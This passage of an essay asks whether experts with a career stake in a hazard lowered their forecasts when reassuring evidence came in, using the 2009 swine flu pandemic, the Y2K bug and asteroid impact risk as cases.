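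The same day, the BMJ, a British medical journal, published an investigation reporting that three experts on an earlier WHO committee had ties to companies that made antiviral drugs. In 2004, that committee had advised WHO to recommend that governments stockpile such drugs. The BMJ also criticised WHO for not telling the public about its advisers' interests.

WHO replied within a week that the pandemic was real, that commercial interests had not influenced its decisions, and that it had not changed the definition of a pandemic. It conceded that it needed to be more open about conflicts of interest. Its answer about the definition was misleading. WHO's April 2009 guidance kept the general meaning of "pandemic" but removed five references to severity as a factor officials might consider when moving between phases of a flu pandemic. Officials had been working on this revision for years, so they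 did not devise it for swine flu, but they published it just as the virus was emerging.

The charges were commercially plausible because a phase 6 declaration activated some governments' vaccine contracts, including Britain's. Mandeville and colleagues found that British academics with industry ties tended to give newspapers higher assessments of the risk. But by 11 June the virus had spread widely enough to meet the criteria for phase 6, so the declaration can be explained without commercial influence. The BMJ's evidence about the three experts concerned advice given five years before the pandemic, so it doesn't show whether they or anyone else responded too little to reassuring evidence in 2009.

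WHO had already appointed an outside committee, chaired by Fineberg, the co-author of the 1978 study, to review its response. The committee's March 2011 draft report found "no evidence of malfeasance", according to CIDRAP's *Pandemic review committee defends WHO response*. The draft praised WHO for deploying experts quickly but said it had struggled to describe the pandemic's severity and to clear up confusion about the definition. WHO had kept the names of its Emergency Committee members secret to protect them from outside pressure. The reviewers understood this reason but thought the secrecy had encouraged suspicion.

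The draft also warned that the world was badly prepared for a severe pandemic, as Infection Control Today's *Review Committee Supports WHO's Pandemic Response* reported. The final report made 15 recommendations, and the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, urged member states to support them, according to WHO's *Role of the IHR in the H1N1 Outbreak and Response*.

A finding of no malfeasance is good evidence against the claim that officials invented a pandemic for profit, but weaker evidence against motivated reasoning, which can be entirely sincere. To check for motivated reasoning, the committee would have needed its subjects' private estimates from several dates in 2009, and flu specialists do not usually keep such records.

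### How many people died

Laboratories around the world confirmed about 18,500 deaths from the new virus. The true number was far higher, because most people who died of flu were never tested. In 2012, Fatimah Dawood of the CDC and colleagues estimated in The Lancet Infectious Diseases that the virus had killed about 284,000 people in its first year (range roughly 152,000 to 575,000). They estimated that 80% of the deaths were in people younger than 65, and that about half were in Africa and southeast Asia, where surveillance was poor. WHO had therefore been right to say in 2009 that nobody knew how severe the pandemic was in poorer countries.

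Even the top of that range is well below WHO's old best case of 2 million deaths. It is comparable to the number of people who die of seasonal flu in a typical year, which later researchers estimated at 290,000 to 650,000 from respiratory causes alone. But most people who die of seasonal flu are old. In 2010, Cécile Viboud and colleagues tried to account for this by counting years of life lost in the United States. By their highest estimate, swine flu took 1.97 million years of life, compared with 1.69 million in the 1968 pandemic and about 594,000 in a recent bad flu season.

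Years of life lost is a reasonable measure, but flu experts began to emphasise it only after the number of deaths proved low. Earlier plans, including WHO's best case, had measured severity by deaths. Experts could have turned to the new measure because they were determined to keep presenting swine flu as serious, or because they had just noticed that the victims were unusually young.

The 1976 warning was a false alarm, because swine flu never spread beyond Fort Dix. The 2009 pandemic probably killed hundreds of thousands of people, so that year's warning was wrong only about the scale. The feared repeat of 1918 did not happen, nor did the 65,000 British deaths in the July worst case.

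Precautions explain little of that difference. Britain's large summer wave ended before any vaccine was available, and in many countries the vaccine arrived as the main wave was ending. Antiviral drugs and school closures may have saved some lives, and Hine says nobody can know how many, but they are unlikely to have reduced 65,000 deaths to 457. The low death toll was therefore mainly evidence about the virus, and experts had good reason to lower their estimates of its severity sharply.

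### Separating the causes of delay

In June 2010, two risk-communication specialists who thought WHO had been right to raise the alarm tried to explain why it had not since softened its warnings. They suggested that officials feared people would stop taking precautions, disliked changing an established message, found uncertainty hard to express, and did not want to offend bereaved families or appear to yield to critics. Officials could have had any of these motives without a career stake in flu. The dates help show which motives could explain each delay.

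Fear of a worse second wave was reasonable in the summer of 2009. The 1918 pandemic began with a mild wave, and the 1968 pandemic hit Europe harder in its second winter. An official who took these precedents seriously could accept that the virus had been mild so far and still want precautions to continue. But fear of a second wave wasn't a good reason to avoid the word "mild", because WHO could have called the pandemic mild so far and warned that it might get worse. It also cannot explain the refusal to declare "post-peak" in June 2010, because the definition of that period included a warning about further waves. Officials might still have wanted to see how the Southern Hemisphere's 2010 winter went before relaxing, and their August announcement came towards the end of it.

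Reluctance to yield to critics is a better explanation for the later delay than for the earlier one. Accusations of a "fake pandemic" gained attention only in late 2009, months after Fukuda had settled on the word "moderate". By June 2010, two prominent attacks were about to appear, and announcing that the pandemic had passed its peak might have looked like an admission of guilt.

Vaccine contracts explain why Britain kept receiving doses it no longer needed, but they are a poor explanation for WHO's delay in ending phase 6. The declaration of phase 6 had already activated the contracts, and in April 2010, while phase 6 was still in force, Britain agreed to cut its order. Manufacturers had more to gain from the declaration than from a delay in ending it.

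A career stake in influenza could have affected WHO's judgement, but many of the British scientists had one too and revised quickly, so the stake alone cannot explain the difference. WHO's job was harder because it had to describe the whole world, including countries with almost no data. It also had more to lose as an institution if a worse wave followed. Its severity assessment was a single word, whereas SAGE could lower a number in stages without appearing to reverse itself.

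It is unclear what WHO officials privately believed. The two specialists asked contacts in WHO's regional offices whether they or their colleagues thought the pandemic had been worse than mild, and those who replied said no. This suggests that some officials had privately lowered their estimates of its severity while WHO's public message stayed the same. But the specialists chose people they already knew, and other sources told them that some senior flu officials sincerely thought "mild" was wrong.

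### Alert levels since 2009

In 2013, WHO replaced its six numbered phases with broader ones, including a transition phase for scaling back the response. It also advised countries to base their actions on their own risk assessments. This would make it easier for a government to scale back its response before WHO does, as Britain did in 2010.

The International Health Regulations, the treaty under which WHO declares international emergencies, had only one level of emergency until amendments adopted in 2024 added a higher one, called a pandemic emergency. The amendments took effect for most countries in September 2025. An infectious disease qualifies as a pandemic emergency if it meets the criteria for an international emergency and requires rapid international action involving the whole of government and society. It must also be spreading widely in several countries, or be at high risk of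 doing so. In addition, it must be overwhelming their health systems and causing substantial social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing both.

Wide spread alone is therefore no longer enough to trigger the highest alert. The 2009 virus might have qualified in its first weeks, when reports from Mexico suggested a high risk of severe disruption, but that level would have been hard to justify by the following winter. In principle, WHO could then have lowered the alert without declaring the danger over, by ending the pandemic emergency and keeping the ordinary one.

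## The Y2K computer bug

The Y2K bug, unlike a pandemic, had a deadline known years ahead. Much of the evidence about its severity arrived before that deadline, while the people who had warned about it could still change their forecasts. Some countries and companies also prepared far more than others, which makes it easier to judge whether precautions explain why so little went wrong.

### The two-digit date

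Storage was expensive on early computers, so programmers usually recorded only the last two digits of a year. A program might then read "00" as 1900 and get ages, interest payments or expiry dates wrong. The first errors appeared years before 2000. Martyn Thomas, who led Deloitte Consulting's Y2K teams, recalls in an oral history from Columbia Engineering that a British shop received tinned meat in the late 1980s with a use-by date of 01/00. The shop's software rejected the meat as more than 80 years old.

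Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, describes how people extended a plausible claim about old mainframe programs to personal computers and then to all kinds of electronic devices. Many devices contain embedded chips, small processors that control equipment such as lifts and power stations. Engineers often could not repair these chips without replacing the equipment. Thomas (2017) explained in a lecture that the bug could make very many systems fail at once, whereas an ordinary bug affects one at a time. Some people expected the failures to spread from one industry to the next. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion on preparations, and worldwide estimates run as high as US$500 billion.

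Quiggin, an Australian economist, argued in 1999 that most organisations should "fix on failure", which meant repairing programs only when they went wrong. He made an exception for the few critical systems that could not safely stop. He had taken this position in newspapers before the deadline, so his reputation depended on the danger being small.

### Reassuring evidence before the deadline

The fear of embedded chips faded first. Giga Information Group, a consultancy, had warned that they might be the most serious part of the problem. In January 1999 it reported that they would not have the crippling effect it had expected, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Awareness Is Helping Cool the Y2K Fever* (1999). About 3% of chips had minor faults, which usually required someone to reset a date or restart a device. A group of eight American phone companies found no serious problems in nearly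 2,000 tests. In early 1999, experts projected that 2% to 3% of chips would fail, but by the last quarter the projection had fallen to 0.001%, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000).

Many people had predicted failures on 1 January and 9 September 1999, but both dates passed quietly. Many organisations also began their 2000 financial year in April or July 1999, before they had finished their repairs, and none had serious problems, as Quiggin wrote in a blog post, *An echo of Y2K* (2009).

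Quiggin based a forecast on these quiet months and on figures from Gartner, a consultancy that sold advice on Y2K. According to Quiggin's 2004 working paper, Gartner expected 35% of all failures to occur during 1999, 10% around 1 January 2000 and 55% during the rest of 2000. That implied about two failures after 1999 for every one during it. Nobody had reported a critical system failure in 1999, so Quiggin's best estimate of critical failures in 2000 was zero, even without further repairs.

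A simple calculation gives a sense of how confident Quiggin should have been in that zero. It assumes that a real danger would have caused about ten critical systems to fail, independently of one another. On Gartner's figures, three or four of those failures should have come in 1999, and the chance of none was about 3%. A quiet 1999 would then be about 33 times as likely if the danger was not real as if it was. Someone who began the year thinking there was a 20% chance that the danger was real should have ended it below 1%.

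By mid-1999, however, the evidence was much weaker. Computerworld's *Y2K failures to increase soon, says Gartner* (1999) reported that in May Gartner expected the rate of failures to accelerate from the middle of the year. Computerworld's *Y2K effects last throughout 2000* (1999) reported that Gartner's autumn forecast put 25% of failures in the last quarter of 1999. If 35% were due in the whole year, only 10% were due by the end of September. In the example, the chance of seeing no critical failures by then would be 37%, and seeing none should have lowered the estimate only from 20% to about 8%. Gartner's figures alone are therefore too weak to support Quiggin's description of the evidence as "clearly decisive" by mid-1999.

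### Which systems the quiet dates tested

Gartner's percentages covered failures of every kind, and most early ones were likely to be in accounting and payroll programs, which work with future dates. A power station's controls might not have to handle a date in 2000 until midnight on 31 December. If only 5% of critical failures were due before then, a quiet 1999 should have lowered a 20% estimate to no less than 13%.

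Some trigger dates were better tests than others. People feared that on 9 September, programs might mistake 9/9/99 for a code that programmers had used to mark the end of a file. This fault differs from reading "00" as 1900, so a quiet day was only weak evidence about January. The new financial years were a better test because they made programs handle dates in 2000, though mainly in financial systems. In August 1999, the clocks in the GPS satellite navigation system reset to zero, which tested equipment that depends on the current time. In the comments under a later blog post, *Y2K*, Quiggin says that this also went smoothly. For embedded chips, the direct tests were better evidence than any of these dates.

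Y2K faults also occurred in 1999. Cap Gemini, another consultancy, regularly surveyed large American companies. In December 1997, 7% had already had a Y2K failure, and by March 1998, 37% had, according to a February 1999 report by the U.S. Senate committee. The figure reached 75% by September 1999, according to ESJ's *The Y2K Bug Has Already Struck En Masse* (1999). The most common result was a financial miscalculation or loss. More than a third of the companies had problems with customer service or supplies, and 99% expected failures to increase.

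These surveys support the programmers' view that the fault was common and Quiggin's view that it did little harm. Three-quarters of the largest companies had suffered a failure, but the public had noticed almost none of these failures. By the autumn of 1999, anyone who had assumed that a date error in a large company would cause serious disruption had good reason to reconsider.

Thomas did reconsider, although he had a clear career stake as the leader of Deloitte's Y2K work. He recalls becoming "pretty confident that all would be well" because failures had not increased sharply as the deadline approached. Quiggin's inference was similar. But Thomas still stored dried food and filled the baths with water, because a Y2K expert whose family ran out of either would have "felt very silly". He gave this account twenty years later, so he may remember being calmer than he was.

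### Warners who changed their forecasts

Peter de Jager, a Canadian programmer, brought the bug to wide attention in 1993 with an article called "Doomsday 2000". From then until 2000, he says, Y2K was his full-time job. Few people had a larger career stake in it, yet in March 1999 he published an article called "Doomsday Avoided". Rachel Chalmers reported that he thought banks, phone companies and power companies, which society cannot do without even briefly, were in good shape, and that other people criticised him for changing his mind. In the middle of that year he told a newspaper that he had no survival supplies to photograph. He spent New Year's Eve on a flight to London.

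De Jager credited repairs for the change. "We've finally broken the back of the Y2K problem," he wrote. If repairs had averted the hazard, he could lower his forecast without withdrawing his original warning, and even count the good news as a success. He has never accepted that the danger was small all along. According to IT World Canada, he told reporters just after the deadline that it was too early to call the threat over, although he expected only minor glitches.

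When Edward Yardeni, the chief economist at Deutsche Bank Securities, began studying the bug, he saw a 30% chance that it would cause a severe global recession. He later raised this to 60%, according to American Banker's *Economist Warns of Recession from Year-2000 Bug*. In July 1998 he raised it again, to 70%, because repairs were moving too slowly, American Banker reported. By March 1999 he had lowered it to 45%, citing progress at home but poor reports from overseas.

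Yardeni seems to have changed his view much less over the rest of 1999. In mid-December he was still forecasting a steep drop in growth for the first half of 2000. Deseret News' *Economists euphoric about the prospect for 2000* describes a survey in which he was one of only two economists predicting a recession, and the other based his forecast on share prices. On 3 January 2000, Yardeni said that if the next few days went smoothly, "I'll say I was wrong", according to IndustryWeek's *Economist Yardeni Concedes Y2K-Related Recession Unlikely*.

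De Jager had more income at stake than Yardeni but revised his view sooner. A simple theory of career stakes would predict the opposite, though two people are too few to establish a pattern. Yardeni was more willing to admit a mistake once the date had passed, probably because he had made a forecast that anyone could check. De Jager had said that disaster would follow if nobody acted, and since people did act, no outcome could prove him wrong.

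Edward Yourdon, a well-known software consultant, said in March 1999 that he had grown more pessimistic. A year earlier he had predicted that New York and a dozen other American cities would resemble Beirut in January 2000, and he had moved to rural New Mexico. He softened this forecast in October 1999, according to the computer scientist Peter Norvig. Yourdon had a serious argument, since about 15% of large programming projects finish late and repairs usually introduce one new error for every thousand lines of code. But Young found in *Reflection on Y2K* that even companies that started late usually met the deadline. Paul Ingevaldson, who ran technology at the hardware retailer Ace, says in the Columbia oral history that this was partly because users could not keep changing what they wanted, as they do in most software projects. After the deadline, Yourdon said that the threat from embedded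 chips might have been exaggerated, but that it was "far too early" to say so, according to the Co-Intelligence Institute.

Gartner also became less alarmed. It had once forecast that about 40% of companies worldwide, and half of those in Japan and India, would have a critical system fail, according to Computerworld's *Japan China face Y2K crunch*. By autumn 1999 it expected isolated failures in most regions and thought companies would fix most of them promptly. In March 1999, however, it had raised its estimate of the total cost of Y2K from at most $600 billion to $2 trillion, to include companies' spending on risk assessment and contingency plans.

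Some defenders of the programmes said the expected harm would come later. Quiggin's working paper notes that a writer adjusted Gartner's figures in a January 2000 article and suggested that only 5% of problems had emerged so far. On Gartner's earlier figures, more than 40% should have appeared by mid-January. The article listed sixteen more critical dates during 2000. Someone who postpones the danger each time a date passes without serious problems never has to lower their estimate of it.

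### Warnings to travellers

On 8 November 1999, Taskforce 2000, a private British body with semi-official standing, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. Gartner had named Germany among the countries making the most progress shortly before. The American and Australian governments planned to withdraw all but essential embassy staff from some poorly prepared countries, and partly did so.

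Several Western governments then quietly dropped plans to evacuate diplomats from Eastern Europe, although countries there had done little more to prepare. This suggests that officials had privately lowered their estimates of the danger. Other officials were openly calm. In November 1999, Robert Shapiro of the US Commerce Department compared Y2K to a marathon runner's tangled shoelace in the foreword to Brown and Campbell's *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (1999).

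Quiggin attributes the continued caution mainly to managers facing more blame for doing too little than for doing too much. A manager who favoured fixing systems only after they failed risked a lawsuit if anything broke. Quiggin accepts that many consultants profited from Y2K but thinks they amplified an existing concern. On this account, most of the excess caution came from people whose careers did not depend on the bug.

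Quiggin adds that only English-speaking countries responded on a large scale, partly because their legal systems make such lawsuits more likely. But the Senate committee's report cites analysts who believed that Denmark and the Netherlands, which have different legal traditions, spent about as much per person as the United States.

### Countries and firms that did little

Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999. Months before the deadline, its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. Italians repaired only critical systems, and most foreign experts thought even those repairs inadequate. Much of Eastern Europe did almost nothing to prepare, and neither did many small businesses and schools in richer countries. All of them, including Italy, had few problems, if any. In Slovenia, for example, a weekly magazine appeared with the wrong date.

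If precautions had prevented a disaster in the United States, these places should have suffered one. The Senate committee found the result at home "not unexpected" but the result abroad "somewhat surprising". It suggested four explanations:

- Forecasters knew little about how far other countries relied on computers.
- Late starters did more repairs in the last two months of 1999 than anyone realised, using tools and lessons from countries that had started earlier. Some simply set their clocks back.
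- Multinational companies had prepared their foreign sites and influenced the countries around them.
- Contingency plans worked well, because many organisations switched to manual operation or kept extra staff on duty.

Stuart Umpleby, who also looked into why late starters did so well, adds that some switched off equipment that was vulnerable only at the moment the date changed.

American officials also suggested that poorly prepared countries were less technically advanced. Quiggin calls this absurd for Italy, where computers were everywhere, and points out that countries with older mainframes should have had more trouble. He also doubts that late starters could have relied on American work if someone had to check each device individually, as experts had claimed. This last argument is weaker, because people could share software tools and lists of faulty products even if they had to check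 each device.

Quiggin argues more convincingly that if late starters could copy others' solutions and finish in two months, Australia could have done the same. The committee's explanations may show that the bug was dangerous, but they also imply that a much cheaper response would have worked in most places. Not every country could have waited, though, because someone had to develop the solutions first.

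American officials came close to conceding that small firms could have waited to fix Y2K problems until they appeared. The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which coordinated preparations, wrote in its final report that firms tend not to report problems they fix quickly. It added that, in companies' experience before 2000, most Y2K problems "could be fixed without people being inconvenienced". Quiggin replies that this describes fixing on failure.

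Some failures went unreported. Australia, Britain, Germany and 29 other countries listed no incidents on the official international website, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* reports that Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee, said many people abroad had been too embarrassed to talk about their problems. De Jager argues that a bank unable to move money would never tell the press, for fear of causing a run. But its customers would soon have noticed. Secrecy could hide thousands of small faults, but people would have noticed if the power supply in Italy had failed.

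### Faults that programmers found

Programmers reply that Quiggin overlooks what they saw in their own systems. A programmer at a grocery company, commenting on his 2009 blog post, describes how the project's leader moved the clocks on test systems forward to the end of 1999. In the test, the company could not issue purchase orders or invoices, or take delivery of new products. Another reader says that one part of their organisation refused to cooperate and then collapsed for several days in January 2000. An engineer who worked on laboratory software, commenting on *Y2K*, reports finding faults that would have affected a company testing samples for millions of patients.

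Moving a clock forward is better evidence than a quiet January because it shows what an unrepaired system would have done. These tests make it hard to believe that the whole bug was invented. But people volunteered these stories, and those whose tests found nothing have less reason to write in. Another reader under *Y2K*, who worked on such a project, says others found real problems but he found none.

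Quiggin agrees that organisations needed to repair critical systems before the deadline. The remaining disagreement is about how many systems were critical, and how much more it would have cost to repair the others after they failed. A grocery company might recover from a day without invoices, but a hospital laboratory with perishable samples might not recover so easily. Ace Hardware had a mild failure when a customer display in its Saipan store showed the year 1900 at midnight. The company sent a fix to all its stores before midnight reached the United States.

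### No evaluation, and a quick end

Researchers could have estimated these costs by comparing firms that repaired their systems with similar firms that did not. Quiggin found that no one had seriously evaluated the programmes. The official Australian report was 17 pages and did not compare costs with benefits. The President's Council's report was about 30 pages and mostly described the council's own activities. The Senate committee judged the spending necessary because testimony and research in 1998 and early 1999 had convinced it that the threat was real. That evidence may justify decisions made at the time, but it does not justify keeping to the same plans when estimates of chip failures fell sharply later in 1999.

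Outsiders changed their minds about Y2K. In a 2000 survey of 1,750 computer professionals and consumers, 63% said it had been mostly hype. But 25 years after the deadline, Quiggin wrote that "no one much has changed their mind" among those who had taken part in the debate. People who worked on the repairs still consider them a great success, and sceptics still point to the lack of evaluation. Quiggin is a sceptic himself and still holds the conclusion he reached in 1999.

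Y2K programmes ended quickly. The Senate committee disbanded on 29 February 2000, as its charter required, and the UN-sponsored international centre planned to close the next day. Other programmes meant to run for years shut within months. Gartner had expected companies to spend up to 40% of their computing budgets on Y2K in 2000.

Organisations determined to survive could have cited the remaining critical dates as a reason to continue. But many were temporary, and their staff could return to other work. They could also close while claiming success, as de Jager had done. In its final report, the Senate committee named protecting critical infrastructure from hackers and terrorists as the next major challenge and suggested that the partnerships formed for Y2K could help.

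## Asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes

Specialists on asteroid impacts and giant volcanic eruptions may never see their forecasts tested, whereas people who warned about Y2K knew the date on which theirs would be. These disasters are so rare that a century without one provides almost no evidence about the risk. If an asteroid big enough to disrupt the global climate hits Earth once every 500,000 years on average, the chance of a century without such an impact is 99.98%. Reassuring evidence therefore has to come from research, and because both fields are small, the researchers who find it are often the ones whose careers depend on the danger.

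### The asteroid that was going to come close in 2028

On 11 March 1998, Brian Marsden announced that a mile-wide asteroid, 1997 XF11, would pass very close to Earth in October 2028. Marsden directed the Minor Planet Center, which collects asteroid observations from around the world. According to a critical account by the planetary scientist Clark Chapman (Southwest Research Institute, 1998), Marsden called it "virtually certain" that the asteroid would come within 80% of the Moon's distance and said a collision was "not entirely out of the question".

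The alarm lasted about a day. Marsden's centre had posted the asteroid's calculated positions for 1990, and astronomers soon found it in that year's photographs from Eleanor Helin's search. On 12 March, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) reported in *Asteroid Will Miss Earth by "Comfortable Distance" in 2028* (1998) that the chance of a collision was zero and that the asteroid would miss by about 600,000 miles. Marsden (1998) updated the original statement the same day to discount a collision in 2028.

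In 1998 the astronomer Brian Marsden withdrew his warning that asteroid 1997 XF11 might hit Earth in 2028 as soon as decisive evidence arrived. Photographs from 1990 had extended the record of the asteroid's orbit from three months to nearly eight years, which left little room for motivated reasoning.

Marsden was much less willing to accept that the announcement was a mistake. Chapman reports that in April 1998 Marsden admitted errors of interpretation and said there had never been any chance of an impact, but later disavowed this retraction. In *1997 XF11* (1999), the text of a talk from October 1998, Marsden agreed that a collision in 2028 had been impossible under normal circumstances. But he argued that, on the evidence available in March, a close pass in 2028 could have shifted the orbit enough to cause a collision in 2037 or 2040.

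Marsden also estimated the chance of a collision in a year when the two orbits cross. Earth would have to be at the crossing point when the asteroid arrived. Earth's diameter is about 14 millionths of the length of its orbit, and the asteroid would pass the crossing point in roughly two years out of three, so the chance was almost 1 in 100,000. Marsden thought this was about 100 times the chance that some unknown asteroid of the same size would hit in a given year.

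In a later case study for the Southwest Research Institute (1999), Chapman takes the "small" chance in the original announcement to mean more than 0.1%. Marsden's defence supports a figure at least 100 times lower, and for different years. It justifies asking colleagues to look for the asteroid, which Marsden said was the point, better than it justifies his wording. By then he was telling people that they were safe from 1997 XF11, perhaps for tens of thousands of years. Since nobody was still arguing that the asteroid was dangerous, he seems to have been defending his reputation for competence.

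The episode did the field little obvious harm. NDTV's *An asteroid was streaking towards Earth* reports that later in 1998, NASA set up an office to find 90% of near-Earth objects wider than a kilometre, and Congress held hearings on the impact hazard. In Sawyer's *Asteroid Far-Miss Moves Astronomers to Rethink System*, Marsden's colleague Daniel Green called the false alarm a "wake-up call". But two Hollywood films about impacts also came out that summer, so the false alarm may have contributed little to NASA's and Congress's actions.

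### Rewording the Torino scale

In 1999, a working group of the International Astronomical Union adopted the Torino scale, which rates an asteroid's danger from 0 to 10 based on the probability of a collision and the energy it would release. Richard Binzel of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology devised the scale to help the public judge how seriously to take announcements of possible impacts.

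In December 2004, an asteroid about 300 metres wide, later named Apophis, reached level 4 on the Torino scale, the highest rating any object has received. The chance that it would hit Earth in 2029 peaked at nearly 3% before older images ruled out a collision. In 2005, astronomers changed the scale's description of levels 2 to 4 from "meriting concern" to "meriting attention by astronomers", but did not change how the levels were calculated. According to MIT News, Richard Binzel, who created the scale, said that critics thought the original version was scaring people.

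The new text also explained that further observations would probably reduce the rating to zero. The Planetary Society's *The Torino Scale* gives the current description of level 1 as a routine discovery with "no cause for public attention or public concern". In Astronomy's *Impact risk scale revised*, JPL's Donald Yeomans compared a newly discovered asteroid to a hurricane far out in the Atlantic. Forecasters cannot at first rule out that it will hit Miami, but they usually can later.

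The rewording made the same numbers sound less alarming, and one would not expect that from people trying to keep the public worried. But astronomers who feared looking foolish after each cancelled alarm also had a reason to make the change. Under the blame formula, a growing penalty for needless alarm would have encouraged them to soften their warnings without changing any estimate of risk.

### How a survey lowered the death toll

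Astronomers often express the danger from asteroids as an average number of deaths per year, although nearly every actual year has none. For each size of asteroid, they calculate:

deaths per year = impacts per year × deaths per impact × share of objects not yet found

They then add up the results for all sizes. If asteroids wider than a kilometre hit once every 500,000 years and kill 500 million people on average, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths per year. If astronomers then find 79% of these asteroids and establish that none of the ones they found will hit within a century, the expected toll for that century falls to 210 deaths per year.

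Surveys identify asteroids that will miss Earth, but astronomers can predict this reliably for only about a human lifetime. Surveys do not change the rate of impacts over millions of years.

The calculation requires an estimate of how many asteroids exist. Astronomers make this estimate partly by checking how many of the objects they detect are already in their catalogue. If 79 out of 100 are, the catalogue is about 79% complete, though they have to correct for some objects being easier to see than others.

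NASA commissioned Alan Harris, of the Space Science Institute, to assess the survey's progress. In June 2008, Harris published the main results in a *Nature* commentary, which Morrison (2008) reprinted in *NEO News (07/01/08) Population and impact frequency*. Astronomers had found 742 of an estimated 940 near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre. This was short of the 90% goal, but the asteroids they had found accounted for more than 90% of the risk, because the largest are the easiest to see. None of those found was likely to hit Earth in the next 50 years. Lindley Johnson, of NASA headquarters, used a lower estimate of the total and calculated that the survey was 86% complete. The National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) gave a figure of nearly 85%.

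Harris also found fewer asteroids between about 50 and 500 metres wide than earlier studies had assumed, which cut the estimated risk from smaller objects to about a third of its previous level. Harris put the remaining toll at about 80 deaths per year, down from about 300 in earlier reports, and called it "negligible" compared with other risks in life. Each person's risk of dying from an impact had once seemed comparable to that of dying in an airliner crash, but Harris now compared it to that of dying in a fireworks accident.

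Most other estimates from the period are of a similar size. Science Focus' *Asteroid alert* reports that David Morrison and Chapman put an individual's chance of dying from an impact at about one in 10 million per year. With a world population of 6.7 billion, that is about 670 deaths per year. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, gives NASA's 2003 projection for 2008 as about 150 deaths per year and the National Research Council's 2010 figure as 91. These estimates come from different models, so progress in finding asteroids does not explain all the differences between them.

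The astronomers could take credit for only part of this reduction, the part that came from finding the large asteroids and showing that they would miss. The rest came from a lower estimate of the number of mid-sized asteroids, which implied that earlier reports had overstated the risk about threefold. Harris published this in one of the world's most prominent journals. In 2011, a larger NASA survey also found fewer threatening asteroids than astronomers had expected. The Register (2011) quoted Tim Spahr, Marsden's successor as director of the Minor Planet Center, as saying that the risk of a very large impact without warning had been "substantially reduced".

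Harris also used the new counts to dispute more alarming claims. Some researchers believed that several kilometre-wide objects had struck Earth in the past 12,000 years or so. Harris pointed out that this would require an impact rate about 100 times the one implied by the objects astronomers could see.

### Why look for smaller asteroids?

In 2003, with the search for large asteroids well under way, a NASA study recommended reducing the remaining risk from objects smaller than a kilometre by 90%. Its panel calculated that this would require finding 90% of objects wider than 140 metres. Congress made this target law in the George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act of 2005, with a deadline at the end of 2020. In *Defending Planet Earth from Asteroid and Comet Strikes* (2010), a National Research Council committee warned that NASA could not meet the deadline without more money. The committee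 also wanted NASA to look for objects as small as 30 metres across. By the deadline, astronomers had found only about 40% of the 140-metre objects.

A sceptic could see this as an organisation expanding its mission to survive, as others have done after reaching their first goal. The target size fell from a kilometre to 140 metres as the survey of large objects progressed, and some experts then wanted to lower it to 30 metres. When Harris cut the estimated risk to a third of its earlier value, the 140-metre target did not change. He called that target a "new mantra" and suggested that people might reconsider it, because the cost of finding objects rises steeply as they get smaller.

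People's careers benefited too. Johnson had warned about asteroids as an Air Force officer before NASA hired him to run its observation programme. Scientific American's *Are We Doing Enough to Protect Earth from Asteroids?* reports that, largely through his efforts, the programme "mushroomed" into a Planetary Defense Coordination Office, which he led.

Supporters of the target can reply that it makes sense to turn to the next largest risk after dealing with the largest. A risk can also be worth reducing even if it is negligible for each person. If a $1 billion survey allowed people to prevent 60 of Harris's 80 deaths per year for 50 years, it would cost about $330,000 per life saved. US agencies typically consider it worth spending around $10 million to save one life. The calculation leaves out the cost of deflecting an asteroid, which people would have to pay only if they found one on course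 to hit Earth.

Some of the evidence about small asteroids was also alarming. In 1908, an explosion in the air flattened a large area of Siberian forest near the Tunguska river. Mark Boslough of Sandia National Laboratories suggested that it had released much less energy than people thought, which would mean a smaller object could do that kind of damage. Harris calculated that such events would then occur about every 500 years instead of every 1,500. In 2013, an object about 20 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than 1,000 people, mostly with broken glass. Conway, Yeomans and Rosenburg recount in *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research* that NASA formally took on planetary defence three years later.

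Morrison wrote in 2008 that the number of asteroids and the frequency of impacts were by then "pretty solid". Astronomers disagreed instead about whether the remaining risk was acceptable. The 140-metre target is therefore a poor example of experts rejecting reassuring evidence, since its supporters could accept Harris's lower number and still want the survey. If a career stake influenced them, it probably influenced which risks they thought deserved public money.

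A career stake could also affect how experts describe a number they accept. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) reports in its abstract that an asteroid wider than 140 metres is more likely to hit Earth than an individual is to be struck by lightning. This compares an impact anywhere on the planet with a strike on one person, and most people would survive an impact of that size. Harris's comparison with fireworks uses one person's risk of death from each cause, which makes the danger sound much smaller. Astronomers can defend either comparison if they explain it, as the 2025 paper does.

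### Astronomers and weapons scientists

Felicity Mellor, who studies science communication at Imperial College London, made the best-known case that asteroid research served other interests. In *Colliding Worlds* (2007), she argued that a small group of astronomers had promoted the idea of an impact that could destroy civilisation, and had repeatedly met scientists from the US missile defence programme to discuss how to prevent one. Some of those meetings took place just after the Cold War, when weapons laboratories needed new work. Edward Teller, who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, attended one at Los Alamos in 1992.

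Mellor argued that the astronomers had described asteroids through stories in which technology saves the world, and that these stories drew them towards military solutions. She did not accuse them of lying for money. In *Negotiating uncertainty* (2010), she added that they used numerical risk estimates to manage uncertainty even where the numbers were misleading, and that they tried to control media coverage of the subject.

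Some astronomers did resist the weapons scientists. Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in Nature in 1994 that anyone able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it, and that this might be more dangerous than the asteroids themselves. NASA's first deflection test, in 2022, used no weapon. It crashed a spacecraft called DART into a small asteroid, which shortened the asteroid's orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. But many specialists still think a nuclear explosion would be the only practical way to stop a very large asteroid at short notice, so Mellor's concern remains.

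The meetings show that two groups with different stakes found the same hazard useful, but not that either group responded too little to reassuring evidence, which Mellor did not set out to measure. Harris was still able to publish his much lower estimate of the risk a year after *Colliding Worlds* appeared, even if the astronomers' stories had made them reluctant to accept it.

### The rise and fall of 2024 YR4

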